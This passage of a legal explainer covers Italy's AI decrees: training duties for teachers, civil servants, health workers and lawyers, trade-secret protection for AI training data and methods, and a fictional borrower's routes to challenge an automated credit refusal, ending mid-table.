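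Public accounts have described the money more broadly. Zazoom's *Il decreto sull’intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026) confirms that the published decree provides €100 million for teacher training. In August the education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, called the sum a promise kept, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *Scuola e Intelligenza Artificiale*. If the published article still has the draft's wording, a course on chatbots and teenagers' well-being would fit the plan easily, but one on marking essays with AI would be harder to justify.

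The plan's funding of up to €100 million comes entirely from an existing national school programme that the EU co-finances, *PN Scuola e Competenze 2021–2027*. Other school projects could have used this money. The ministry must follow the programme's rules on which spending is eligible and how much goes to each part of the country.

Italy's state schools have roughly 900,000 teachers, so the full sum would come to about €110 each. That could pay for a good online course for everyone or several days of in-person training for a minority. It would not pay for much of the teachers' time.

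At least one union is worried about the time AI training will take. In July, the ministry's position was that the training was compulsory for teachers and for schools' administrative and technical staff, according to a news item on Zazoom. The same month, Castellana, of the teachers' union Gilda, objected that innovation could not rest on "disguised volunteering", La Tecnica della Scuola reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, formazione docenti obbligatoria*. The draft leaves the organisation of training to the minister's decree and provides no extra pay for the hours.

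### Adult education centres

Italy has about 130 provincial centres for adult education (CPIA), which teach Italian to immigrants and help adults obtain school qualifications. Article 38 gives them the task of opening AI courses. The centres must take account of what people have already learned at work or on their own, and set criteria for recognising what they know at the end of the course.

The teaching is meant to be practical. A centre might, for example, ask a group of unemployed adults to write job applications with a chatbot and then find the mistakes. The labour ministry, with the education ministry and the regions, must record the skills in national systems that match people with jobs.

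The centres may work with local authorities, companies and accredited training bodies, and will probably need to, since the draft gives them no money or staff for the new courses. Each centre decides how much to offer, and one short course a year might be enough to comply.

### Universities, academies and technical institutes

Under Article 42, higher education institutions must include AI in their courses in a way that suits each degree. Graduates should understand how the systems work, use them with an awareness of the law, and interpret their predictions and recommendations correctly. The draft defines the minimum content by what students should be able to do rather than by a list of topics. A law faculty could meet this requirement with a seminar on AI-generated evidence, and an engineering faculty with a joint laboratory for engineering and law students.

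Under the draft, the university ministry will monitor universities and the state-recognised academies of art, music and dance every year. A ministerial decree will define the indicators, after the national evaluation agency ANVUR has given its opinion, and link the results to the part of state funding that rewards performance. Even without new money, a university that ignores AI could therefore lose some of its existing funding to one that does not.

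The draft also covers the ITS Academies, which offer technical training after secondary school in close cooperation with companies. It gives priority to those specialising in information technology as places to develop and teach applied AI.

Academics can also help to train people outside the university, for instance by teaching courses for professional bodies under an agreement with their institution. Universities will count this work when they assess academics' careers. This incentive is useful because many of the other groups need teachers. However, academics also have a role in the sandbox, and the same few specialists may be needed for both.

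### Civil servants and court staff

The rule for civil servants is the vaguest in the chapter. Article 39 makes the minister for public administration responsible for steering and coordinating recruitment, basic and continuing training, and retraining. The minister can use the National School of Administration and sign agreements with universities. The article does not set a number of training hours or give employees a right to a course.

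A ministerial directive of January 2025 already sets a target of 40 hours of training a year for each public employee. A welfare office could use some of those hours to teach its staff when to distrust a program that assesses claims. Article 4 applies to public bodies as well as companies.

Law 132/2025 already provided for AI training in the courts, and Article 44 of the draft specifies what it must include: how to write instructions for an AI system, cybersecurity, the law, and the effects on the organisation of the courts and on people's rights. The training must vary with a person's job and the risk of the system, and it must be updated periodically. A clerk who uses a program to allocate courtrooms needs less training than a judge who consults one about how the law applies to a case. Staff who oversee a high-risk system must learn how to do so.

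Judges and prosecutors train through their own school, the *Scuola superiore della magistratura*, while the justice ministry trains everyone else. This keeps the ministry from deciding what judges learn about tools that might influence their decisions.

### Health workers

Doctors, nurses and other health professionals must already earn credits in the national continuing education programme (ECM). Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) confirms that the published decree changes this programme.

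The draft requires the national commission that runs ECM to reserve a percentage of each person's three-year requirement for AI, covering technical, ethical and legal aspects. The usual requirement is 150 credits. If the commission chose 5% (an invented figure), a nurse would need 7.5 credits on AI. Her total would stay the same, so she would take fewer courses on other subjects.

The procedure is more complicated than it needs to be. Under Article 45 of the draft, the state and the regions have six months to agree on the inclusion of AI courses in ECM. Under Article 48, the national commission chooses the percentage. The two provisions can work together if the agreement sets the framework and the commission sets the percentage, but a delay in one could hold up the other.

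Health managers have separate training rules. By 23 April 2027 Agenas, the agency that supports the regional health services, must choose AI programmes for the courses that future hospital directors have to take. The regions continue to organise those courses. Training directors may matter more than nurses' training credits, since directors decide which systems a hospital buys and whether its staff have time to check the results.

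Two dentists' associations, Andi and Aio, focused their response on training and professional responsibility, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *IA in odontoiatria. Dal 23 ottobre nuove regole per gli studi* (2026).

### A lawyer's compulsory hours

Elena, a fictional lawyer in Piacenza, represents Marta in the case about Marta's dismissal. She uses an AI program to search for judgments and write a first draft of the claim. As a deployer, she has to support the AI literacy of her secretary and trainee. Article 4 of the AI Act doesn't clearly require a lawyer who works alone to train herself, but the decree does.

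Article 45 of the draft requires professional bodies to include AI in both initial and continuing training. The courses have a technical part on how the systems work, a legal part on the rules for using them, and an ethical part on professionals' own responsibility and what they must tell clients. Law 132/2025 already requires professionals who use AI to tell their clients so in plain language.

The decree doesn't set the number of training hours. professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (2026) confirms that, under the published text, the national councils of the professions have six months to amend their training rules and introduce a minimum number of hours. So nothing changed for Elena on 23 October 2026. Her duty begins when the National Bar Council's new rules take effect, which should be by 23 April 2027.

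If the council chose six hours of AI training over three years, it would have to decide how many credits each hour earns and whether they count towards the 60 that lawyers need in that period under its 2014 regulation. Elena would have more training to do unless the credits counted, in which case she could replace another course. The council would also need a transitional rule for lawyers already partway through a three-year period. A lawyer who skips compulsory training can face disciplinary proceedings.

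The six-month deadline is short because the councils must also obtain any opinion or approval required from their supervising ministry. For lawyers, this involves the justice minister. The explanatory report mentions no penalty for a council that misses the deadline.

Legislative Decree 216 of 25 November 2026 rewrote the rules of the legal profession in 95 articles and took effect the next day, according to NT+ Diritto's *Riforma forense in “Gazzetta”*. The National Bar Council may therefore have to adapt its training rules to this reform and Decree 179 at the same time.

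The duty is lighter for professions without an official register, such as tax consultants or interpreters. The federations of their associations must cover AI in the courses they promote where it is relevant to the work. They must also publish how they check that members keep up to date.

### Fees that depend on the AI's risk class

Under Article 49 of the published decree, the use of AI "may" lead to an adjustment of a professional's fair compensation, in relation to the system's risk class, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati*. Ministers have twelve months, until 23 October 2027, to add this to the decrees that set the standard fees for each profession. The legislative decree contains no percentages and no automatic increase.

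Law 49 of 2023 requires "fair compensation" for professionals who work for powerful clients, such as banks, insurers, large companies and public bodies, by making fees below the official parameters unlawful. The law would cover Elena if she advised the Verona bank. Marta is a private individual, so she and Elena can agree on any fee. The parameters would still matter in Marta's case because a judge uses them to decide how much the losing side pays towards the winner's legal costs.

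Elena would probably get nothing extra, because Annex III covers programs that help judges, arbitrators and mediators, but not a private lawyer's search program. If her program did count as high-risk and the minister allowed 10% more for work with such systems, a €5,000 fee under the parameters would rise to €5,500, which the warehouse would owe if it lost.

An AI system's risk class reflects the harm it can do to the people it affects, so it is a poor guide to how much work the system creates for a professional. The best-known danger for lawyers is that ordinary chatbots invent judgments. In March 2025, a court in Florence found that a filing cited rulings ChatGPT had made up. Elena has to check every citation, whatever the program's risk class. A dentist's software for finding decay in X-rays is more likely to be high-risk, because many such programs are medical devices, like the Padua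 start-up's software.

It is also uncertain whether fees will rise. The explanatory report justifies an increase by the additional skills, checks and responsibility that riskier systems require, but NT+ Diritto points out that the law itself does not include one. The article mentions only an adjustment, which could be up or down.

The Organismo congressuale forense, which represents lawyers politically, wants the ministers to settle this in lawyers' favour. It asks them to count the cost of licences, computer security and training, and the time spent preparing instructions for the AI and checking its output. Paolo Rossi and Vincenzo Caprioli, who speak for it on AI, warn that the technology must not become an excuse to pay lawyers less.

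Clients could reply that a task that now takes three hours instead of ten should cost less. The parameters for court work depend on the value of the claim and the stage of the case, not on hours, so Elena would keep the whole benefit of working faster unless the minister lowered the parameters. The lawyers' argument is strongest for the cost of checking, which is real but hard for a client to see. It is weaker for licences, which lawyers buy because they save time.

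The parameters already contain one technological incentive, which lets a judge raise a lawyer's fee by up to 30% for electronic documents with links that make them easier to consult. The judge can see those links in the file, but for AI would need to know which program the lawyer used, its class and how far the lawyer relied on it.

The reform of the legal profession also creates a smaller problem here. Article 49 refers to the fee rules in the 2012 law on the profession, which the reform replaces, according to Studio Cataldi's *Riforma dell’ordinamento forense 2026*. The reference probably now applies to the corresponding rule in the new decree, but it would help if the minister confirmed this.

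For architects and engineers, the update also covers the decree that public bodies use to calculate the starting price in tenders for design work, as professione Architetto notes. Changing that decree would directly change what a town council pays for the design of a school building.

### Can the duties be met without new money?

In June the government said its whole AI strategy depends on training, in a statement reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026). But the ban on new spending also covers training, and the draft assigns no specific sum for it apart from the €100 million.

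The rules for health workers and the professions can probably work on these terms. Both groups already have to study, accredited organisations already offer the courses, and professionals often pay for their own. A council can change the mix of subjects at almost no cost to the state. But this leaves less time for other subjects, and thousands of people may sit through the same introductory webinar because it is the cheapest way to collect the hours.

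Courts and public offices could also redirect existing training, at least for general courses. Teaching a judge or a welfare officer to oversee a particular high-risk system costs more, because it requires someone who knows that system and time away from cases. The AI Act will require this training even if the office has not secured funding for it.

Schools and adult education centres have the hardest task. A centre that opens an AI course needs a teacher, and without extra funds it must take those hours from something else, perhaps Italian lessons. Teachers can attend training paid for by the €100 million, but EU rules allow spending on the programme behind that money only until the end of 2029, while training under Article 37 is supposed to continue throughout a teacher's career.

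## A developer whose training data or algorithms are copied

Chapter IV of the decree, on training AI systems, concerns developers whose data or methods someone else has taken. It has two short articles. One adds a paragraph on AI to Italy's Industrial Property Code (Legislative Decree 30 of 2005), and the other confirms which courts hear disputes.

Studio Cataldi confirms that the published decree covers trade secrets in the components used to train AI. The wording below comes from Articles 49 and 50 of the draft. These are probably Articles 52 and 53 of the published decree, since the article on professional fees also moved three places later.

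### What Italian law treats as a trade secret

Article 98 of the code protects business information and technical know-how that someone lawfully controls, if it passes three tests:

- **Secrecy.** Experts in the field don't generally know the information and can't easily obtain it. The test looks at the exact combination of elements, so a secret can consist of items that are each public.
- **Economic value.** The information is valuable because it is secret. As Fabiani (2026), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie. Rubrica di aggiornamento dell'OGID*, explains, this means the advantage over competitors that secrecy gives, not the price of the asset.
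- **Reasonable protective measures.** The holder has taken adequate steps to keep the information secret, such as access controls and confidentiality clauses.

Article 99 lets the holder stop others from improperly acquiring, using or disclosing the secret. It also applies to a company that gets the secret from someone else, if the company knew or should have known that the source had no right to pass it on. Claims expire after five years.

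| | Trade secret | Patent | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Valuable secret information | A new technical invention | An original form of expression, such as text or source code |
| How to get it | Keep the information secret | Apply, and accept publication | Create the work |
| How long it lasts | As long as the secret does | 20 years from the application | 70 years after the author's death |
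| Can a competitor use the same idea if it finds it independently? | Yes | No | Yes |

Patents are poorly suited to training methods because patent law excludes mathematical methods as such and requires developers to publish any method they patent. Copyright covers training code but not the method behind it. ADVANT Nctm's *AI Enters Trade Secret Protection* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, adds that copyright depends on human creativity, while much of the value of AI assets comes from investment, data collection and engineering.

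A dataset may also qualify for the EU's separate database right if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the data. The right lasts 15 years and, unlike trade secret protection, continues after the dataset is published.

### The new paragraph on AI

Under the wording in *Schema di decreto legislativo*, the information that Article 98 protects includes data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI systems, provided they pass the same three tests. The paragraph defines algorithms and mathematical methods as:

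- model architectures, meaning the arrangement of a model's layers and connections;
- optimisation functions, which guide the adjustment of the model during training;
- training procedures and configurations;
- any other technical or computational element that serves the development of AI systems.

According to Senato della Repubblica, the government deliberately kept this definition open so that it could adapt to new technology.

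The list omits weights, the numbers a model learns during training and uses to produce its answers. They are many developers' most valuable file, because a competitor who has them can run the model without training it. According to the explanatory report, the government left weights out because Parliament's mandate concerned training rather than the operation of a finished system, and because it wanted to avoid overlap with the rules on models and how developers release them. The report adds that weights can still qualify under the general rule in the first paragraph of Article 98.

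For weights, a developer would be safer relying on the general rule, because the explanatory report clearly places them outside the new paragraph. The last item in the definition could still cover some weights, since developers often train a new model from an existing model's weights, which then serve the development of an AI system.

Disputes go to the specialised business sections of the ordinary courts, which already hear trade secret cases. These sections decide whether a secret exists and whether someone misused it. The judge can restrict who sees confidential documents, so a developer can defend its secret without making it public.

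### An engineer leaves with three files

Suppose Luca, an engineer at the Padua start-up that makes software for reading brain scans, resigns to join a competitor in Milan and copies three files on his last evening.

The first file is a dataset of 30,000 anonymised scans. One third of the scans came from a public research collection, and the rest were licensed from hospitals. Two radiologists spent a year removing poor images and marking every haemorrhage. The second file contains the training settings, such as how fast the model adjusts and in what order it sees the scans. The third file contains the weights.

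| File | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable measures? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned dataset | Yes, as a whole: the selection and markings are secret, though some scans are public | Yes, it saves a competitor a year's work | Yes, only three people had access | Protected under the new paragraph |
| Training settings | Partly: some come from published papers, but the tested combination doesn't | Yes, if it saves many failed experiments | Doubtful, the file was in a shared folder that former interns could still open | Uncertain |
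| Weights | Yes, the firm has never released them | Yes, a competitor could run the model at once | Yes, the file was encrypted and the firm logged access | Protected under the general rule |

The claim over the settings is the weakest because information has to pass all three tests. The firm could have avoided the problem by closing the interns' accounts. But Luca's copying of the other two files doesn't prove they were inadequately protected, since the law requires only reasonable measures.

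The results would change if the firm had published its weights. ADVANT Nctm points out that public weights, open datasets and well-known architectures don't automatically qualify. The claim over the dataset would also be weaker if the firm had obtained the hospital scans unlawfully, because the Milan company could argue that the firm never lawfully controlled them.

The firm can ask the court to stop Luca and his new employer from using the files, to have the files destroyed and to award damages. Ignoring the court's order can be a crime. Using or revealing a secret learned through one's job is also an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison.

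The Milan company could claim that it didn't know where the files came from, but that would be hard to believe if an engineer from a direct competitor brought it thousands of expertly marked scans. If the company used the scans to train a model, the Padua firm could also try to stop sales of the resulting software, but it would have to prove that the model was trained on them. It would be good evidence if the software repeated mistakes in the Padua firm's markings.

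### Does the provision change the law?

The Padua firm could have made the same claims if Luca had copied the files in September 2026, before the decree took effect. Article 98 already covered technical know-how of any kind, and the three tests and remedies are the same. Senato della Repubblica describes the new paragraph as a clarification that does not make protection automatic or stronger, and Fabiani and ADVANT Nctm agree that it creates no new right. Studio Cataldi calls it an extension of protection, which is misleading if the published text keeps the draft's conditions.

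The clarification still has some practical use, because a developer no longer has to persuade a judge that a mathematical method can be a trade secret and can go straight to the three tests. Investors and buyers also have a clearer basis for valuing a start-up whose main asset is its data.

Weights can still be protected as trade secrets, even though lawmakers listed data and methods but not weights. The Milan company could argue that lawmakers meant to exclude them, but the explanatory report contradicts this. So does EU law, because the 2016 directive on trade secrets protects any information that passes the three tests, and a member state can't offer less protection.

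Parliament had asked for more than a clarification. Article 16 of the AI law gave the government a separate mandate on data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training, according to a dossier from the Camera dei deputati. The government was to regulate their use where necessary, including the rights and duties of anyone who wants to use them. The amendment deals only with what a developer can keep secret and does not settle whose data the developer may use.

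The draft's preamble cites only Article 24 of that law as its mandate, not Article 16. The explanatory report attributes the change in the code to "Article 2 of this decree", although the change is in Article 49. This suggests the chapter began as a separate decree. A defendant might argue that the government had no mandate for the chapter. The argument looks weak, because Article 16 gave the government this power with the same twelve-month deadline, and a court could reach the same result under the old text of Article 98.

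### What competitors may still do

A trade secret gives no monopoly over an idea. According to the explanatory report, the chapter does not affect independent discovery, lawful reverse engineering or freedom of research. If the Milan company's engineers arrived at the same settings through their own experiments, the Padua firm could not object.

Reverse engineering means taking a product apart or testing it to find out how it works. Under the EU directive, a company may do this with a product that is on public sale or that it lawfully possesses, unless a valid contract forbids it. The Milan company could buy the Padua software, run it on its own scans and study where it fails.

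The law is less clear on distillation, in which the Milan company would collect the software's answers to 100,000 scans and train its own model to imitate them. If the licence bans this, the Padua firm has a good case for breach of contract. It may also have a trade secret claim, but that is less certain because every customer can see the answers and the Milan company would never have seen the weights.

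Luca may also use the general skills he gained in Padua, such as spotting a badly labelled scan, but he isn't allowed to reproduce the firm's secret settings, even from memory. Distinguishing general skills from the firm's secrets is often the hardest part of such cases.

Employees can also reveal secrets to report wrongdoing. Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. If Luca had sent ACN part of the dataset because he reasonably believed this was necessary to show that the firm had falsified its tests, his report would not have broken trade secret law.

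### Secrecy and the authorities

The AI Act requires developers to document much of what they would prefer to keep secret. The Padua firm can't withhold its technical documentation or datasets from ACN on the ground that they are trade secrets.

But showing them to ACN doesn't end their protection. As Fabiani notes, Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to keep such information confidential, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must store it securely. The conflict between secrecy and supervision is therefore mostly practical, since a leak from ACN or a notified body could destroy a secret the firm had protected well.

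People outside the authorities have much less access. During the final debate on the AI law, Anna Ascani, a vice-president of the Chamber from the opposition Democratic Party, said her party's amendments had insisted on transparency about algorithms and training methods, according to Deputati PD. Critics of the new paragraph similarly say it could reduce transparency just as EU and Italian law require more of it.

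ADVANT Nctm replies that explaining a decision is different from disclosing the model. A bank can tell a customer that missed payments lowered her credit score without handing over its training data. But the firm accepts that the conflict is real when someone needs the data or the model itself to investigate bias, discrimination or a malfunction.

### Workers and trade secrets

A worker like Marta, who was dismissed from her warehouse job after a program ranked her, might need that kind of access. Emanuela Fiata, writing in the same journal column as Fabiani, warns that secrecy could keep workers from learning the criteria behind a decision, which would prevent them from checking whether a manager really reviewed it. Fiata sees a greater risk when the employer only licenses the software and may not know the criteria either.

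The new paragraph gives employers a weak basis for refusing to tell Marta which facts about her the finished system used, because it covers methods for training a system. An employer can name speed, errors and attendance without revealing those methods.

An older rule is more dangerous for workers. Under Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152 of 1997, employers' duty to inform staff about automated systems doesn't apply to systems protected by industrial and commercial secrecy. Fiata points out that the draft refers to this article, including its exception. An employer could cite the new paragraph to justify using the exception more often.

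The GDPR limits this tactic when a decision is solely automated. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company relying on a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't give secrecy automatic priority.

### What copyright owners can find out

Writers, publishers and photographers want to know whether a developer trained a model on their work. They can learn part of this from the "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content that Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright owners enforce their rights, but under the Act's recitals it should also take account of trade secrets and be broad rather than technically detailed.

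Under the Commission's July 2025 template, a provider names its large public datasets and, for material it collected from the internet, lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller providers list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers don't have to list individual works.

A hypothetical cookbook publisher in Parma might therefore find that a model can reproduce its recipes even though the summary of the model's training data doesn't list its small website. The omission would not prove that the recipes were absent from the training data, because the developer could have taken them from the site or from a copy elsewhere. Italian copyright law lets a judge order the developer to produce documents, with safeguards for confidential information, but the publisher must first present serious evidence for its claim. It would have to show that the model repeats distinctive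 passages from its books before it could see whether they were in the training data.

Developers of specialised systems such as the Padua firm's software don't have to publish a summary of their training data. Their documentation goes to the authorities, so a copyright owner who suspected one of them of copying would have no public summary to consult.

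## A person who believes an AI system has harmed them

A borrower refused a loan usually knows little about the lender's AI system. Chiara, a fictional nurse in Vicenza, applied to the Verona bank on 24 November 2026 for €12,000 to buy a car. The bank's credit scorer rejected her application within seconds, and the bank told her only that the assessment was negative. Chiara has repaid every loan she has had, and she suspects that the scorer treats her irregular night-shift pay as a sign of unstable income. She borrowed the money elsewhere at 12% instead of 7%, which will cost her about €1,375 more over four years.

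She wants to know why the bank refused, to have someone reconsider the decision, and to recover the extra interest. No single procedure offers all three.

### A complaint to the authority

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if they are not the victim. As a bank's customer, Chiara would write to the Bank of Italy, while a phone company's customer would write to ACN.

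If Chiara's complaint led the Bank of Italy to find a breach, the regulator could fine the Verona bank and order it to correct the scorer. That might help the next nurse who applies, but the regulator can't award Chiara compensation or make the Verona bank lend to her.

Her complaint would also be early, because the high-risk duties on credit scoring start in December 2027, even though the article on complaints has applied since August 2026. Until then she could complain under the AI Act mainly about a banned practice, such as the bank scoring her on social behaviour unrelated to her finances. She can already report a breach of banking law to the Bank of Italy, or misuse of her data to the Garante.

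The Italian digital rights organisation Hermes Center (2026) criticises Article 85 for its thin wording and its generic reference to the procedures in EU market surveillance law. It notes that the EU's data protection bodies asked for clearer rights and remedies as early as June 2021. Unlike Article 85, the GDPR requires a data protection authority to inform a complainant of progress or the outcome within three months, and allows the complainant to go to court if it doesn't.

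Market surveillance exists to remove bad products, and an authority with few AI specialists may protect more people by pursuing one serious pattern than by answering every complaint. But complainants still need to know whether anyone has read theirs. Article 18 of the draft of Decree 179 leaves complaint handling to a decree of ACN's director general. That decree probably won't bind the Bank of Italy, which can write its own procedure, so two people with the same grievance could be treated differently.

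### The out-of-court bodies

Italy has three bodies that decide disputes between customers and financial companies out of court. They can hear disputes involving AI, although none of them was created for that purpose.

| Body | Disputes | Maximum claim | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitro Bancario Finanziario (ABF), supported by the Bank of Italy | Banking and payment services | €200,000 | €20 |
| Arbitro per le Controversie Finanziarie (ACF), set up by CONSOB | Investment services | €500,000 | None |
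| Arbitro Assicurativo, supported by IVASS and open since January 2026 | Insurance | Depends on the policy | €20 |

Chiara would use the ABF. She must first complain to the bank, which has 60 days to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she can apply to the ABF without a lawyer for a €20 fee, which the bank refunds if she wins.

The ABF can't order a bank to grant a loan, because lending remains the bank's commercial decision. It can decide whether the bank treated her fairly, for instance whether it gave reasons or ignored proof that its data were wrong, and it can award damages if she documents a loss. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but the name of any bank that ignores one is published, which is usually enough to make banks comply.

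The ABF relies on documents. It hears no witnesses and doesn't appoint an expert to test a scoring model, so it suits a case about a wrong entry in a credit file better than one about biased training data. Chiara's complaint is of the second kind, unless she can first obtain an explanation that shows a simple error.

### An explanation and a second look

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person requests the explanation from the deployer, here the bank, even if another company built the software.

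It is debatable whether this right applies yet. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. The bank could therefore argue that its scorer won't legally be high-risk until 2 December 2027. Chiara could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The bank has the better argument, so borrowers can't safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

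Some people may have to wait longer for a right to an explanation, because the AI Act's exemption for older systems may extend to Article 86. If it does, a bank that kept its old credit-scoring system unchanged would not owe them an explanation under the Act.

Chiara has a better right under consumer credit law. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, a 2023 EU directive lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses the loan must tell her about the automated processing and her right to human involvement. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, four days before Chiara applied for her loan. Italy transposed the directive in *DLGs 31.12.25, n.212* (Governo italiano, 2025).

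This is her quickest route and the only one that could still get her the loan. A loan officer who looked at a year of payslips might see that her income varies from month to month but never falls below a certain level. The officer may also confirm the refusal, because she is entitled only to a review.

The GDPR gives a person a similar right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it will matter most to people whom other EU rules don't cover, such as a self-employed plumber whose business loan a bank employee refused after reading a credit score.

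### Suing the bank

Chiara would have to sue to recover her €1,375 unless the bank pays voluntarily or the ABF decides in her favour. Decree 160/2026 has made such cases easier since 30 September 2026. NT+ Diritto confirms that the published text contains four measures for claimants: access to technical documents, a presumption of causation, a court near the claimant's home and a direct claim against the defendant's insurer. The details below come from Articles 16 to 20 of the draft that the government sent to the Camera dei Deputati and may differ in the published decree.

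None of the four gives her a new ground for compensation. She still needs an ordinary one, such as the bank's failure to act in good faith in handling her application, or a breach of the GDPR. If the scorer used inaccurate data about her, the GDPR is probably the best basis now, and the draft leaves GDPR claims intact.

**Access to evidence.** The judge can order the bank, or another company that holds the evidence, to produce relevant material on how the system works, including its logs, risk management file, technical documentation and information on human oversight. Chiara must first present facts that make her claim plausible, including the link between the scorer's result and her loss. A refusal that arrived within seconds would help show that the decision came from the scorer, and the explanation under consumer credit law could provide the other facts she needs.

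The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the bank disobeys without good reason, the judge can draw conclusions against it. For the four kinds of document just mentioned, the draft has the judge treat Chiara's allegations as admitted, after weighing the other evidence. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a commentary on the published decree, says only that the judge can take a refusal into account, so the final rule may be softer.

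The sanction is much weaker if a software company built the scorer and isn't a party to the case. The company would pay between €1,500 and €10,000 for refusing, which some companies might willingly pay to keep information secret.

This rule covers any claim for damage caused in the use of an AI system, whatever its risk class, so Chiara can rely on it today. But the AI Act doesn't yet require the bank to keep most of these documents, and a judge can't order the bank to produce a log that never existed.

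**The court.** Because she is acting as a private individual, Chiara can sue where she lives, in Vicenza, instead of Verona.

**The insurer.** She can ask the bank whether it has liability insurance for the damage, and it must answer within 30 days. She can then claim directly from the insurer up to the policy's limit, but the bank must also be a party to the case. The insurer can rely on exclusions that were in the contract before the damage occurred. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) points out that the draft created this direct claim without requiring anyone to buy insurance. The claim therefore adds little against a bank, which can pay anyway, and nothing against a small software firm with neither money nor a policy. Compulsory insurance would cover such firms, but insurers have little data on AI losses to set premiums, and start-ups would bear much of the cost.

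### How the presumption of causation works

Suppose the bank instead refused Chiara in January 2028, using a new version of the scorer. By then the AI Act requires the bank, as the scorer's provider, to use sufficiently representative training data. The documents show that the data included almost no shift workers.

Ordinarily she would have to prove that this failing led to her refusal and so to the extra interest. That is hard, because a model combines hundreds of factors and nobody can point to the line of code that rejected her. Under Article 18 of the draft, the court presumes the causal link between a breach of the AI Act and the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise. Chiara must still prove:

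- that the bank breached a duty that the AI Act imposed on it at the time;
- that she suffered a loss, and how much;
- the other conditions of her claim, such as fault, although breaching a legal duty usually counts as fault in Italian law.

The bank can rebut the presumption by showing that it would have refused her anyway. It could retrain the scorer on data that included enough shift workers and run her application again. If the bank's threshold were 600 points and her score rose from 570 to 585, the failing would have made no difference. The bank could also prove that its credit policy excluded her for an unrelated reason, or that the other lender's 12% rate was the best anyone would have offered her, so the refusal cost her nothing.

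The presumption decides the case when the evidence is balanced. Retraining a model several times can give slightly different results. If eight of ten retrained versions still rejected Chiara, the bank would probably have rebutted the presumption, since Italian civil courts decide according to what is more likely than not. If five rejected her and five accepted her, she would win only because of the presumption.

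The presumption is almost useless for her real refusal in November 2026, because the draft applies it only to breaches of the AI Act, and the bank had no high-risk duties to breach then.

The wording of Article 18 is also circular. The presumption of causation applies "when the damage derives from the breach", so on a literal reading a claimant would have to prove causation before the court could presume it. A court will probably avoid this result by requiring only a breach and a loss that could plausibly follow from it, but a defendant has a strong incentive to argue for the literal reading.

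Businesses object more generally that a company could breach a duty with little bearing on the harm, such as a documentation rule, and then have to prove that the breach didn't cause the harm, even though it bought the system and doesn't fully understand it. But the defendant is still better placed than the customer to test the system, and it escapes liability if it shows the breach was irrelevant. The objection is stronger for a small deployer without access to the model. Such a deployer can ask the judge to order the seller to produce evidence only if the final text extends this right beyond the person who claims to have suffered damage.

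Under Article 19 of the draft, a certificate of conformity doesn't by itself exclude liability. But it helps the defendant, because a company that has complied with the AI Act faces no presumption.

### Two European directives

The Italian presumption revives an idea from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have presumed only that the defendant's fault influenced the AI system's output, so the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The Italian presumption covers the whole chain from breach to damage.

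The Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, remains in place. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, expressly including software. It also contains duties to disclose evidence and presumptions of defectiveness and causation. In a doctoral thesis, De Gregorio analyses these as ways of easing the burden of proof.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Decree 160/2026 | Product Liability Directive |
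|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Whoever is at fault | Whoever is liable under ordinary rules | Mainly the manufacturer, without fault |
| Which losses | Those that national law compensates | Those that national law compensates | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
| What the court may presume | Fault influenced the AI's output | The breach caused the damage | The defect, the causal link or both |
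| Use for Chiara | None, never became law | Evidence now, presumption from December 2027 | None, her loss is purely financial |

The Product Liability Directive would help a patient who suffered brain damage after the Padua start-up's software missed a haemorrhage. The patient wouldn't need to prove negligence. In a technically complex case, the court could presume that the software was defective and caused the brain damage if both were likely but excessively difficult to prove.

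Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Decree 160/2026 doesn't transpose it. The draft provides only that it will not affect the future national law. Parliament delegated the transposition of several EU acts in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 17 marzo 2026 n. 36* (2026), but it is unclear whether they include this directive. On 5 December, four days before the deadline, there was no sign of an Italian decree transposing the directive.

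If Italy transposes the directive late, the patient can't rely on it against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The old Italian rules on defective products would still apply. They don't mention software and put the full burden of proof on the victim.

### The new crime in Article 437-bis

Decree 160/2026 introduced the main new offence, Article 437-bis of the criminal code, which covers high-risk AI systems that endanger life or safety. Chiara can't have anyone prosecuted under it, because refusing a loan endangers neither.

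Rijo (2026), in *Italian firms face ad bans over AI-generated content offences*, sets out the published penalties:

| Conduct | If it endangers life or safety | If it endangers State security |
|---|---|---|
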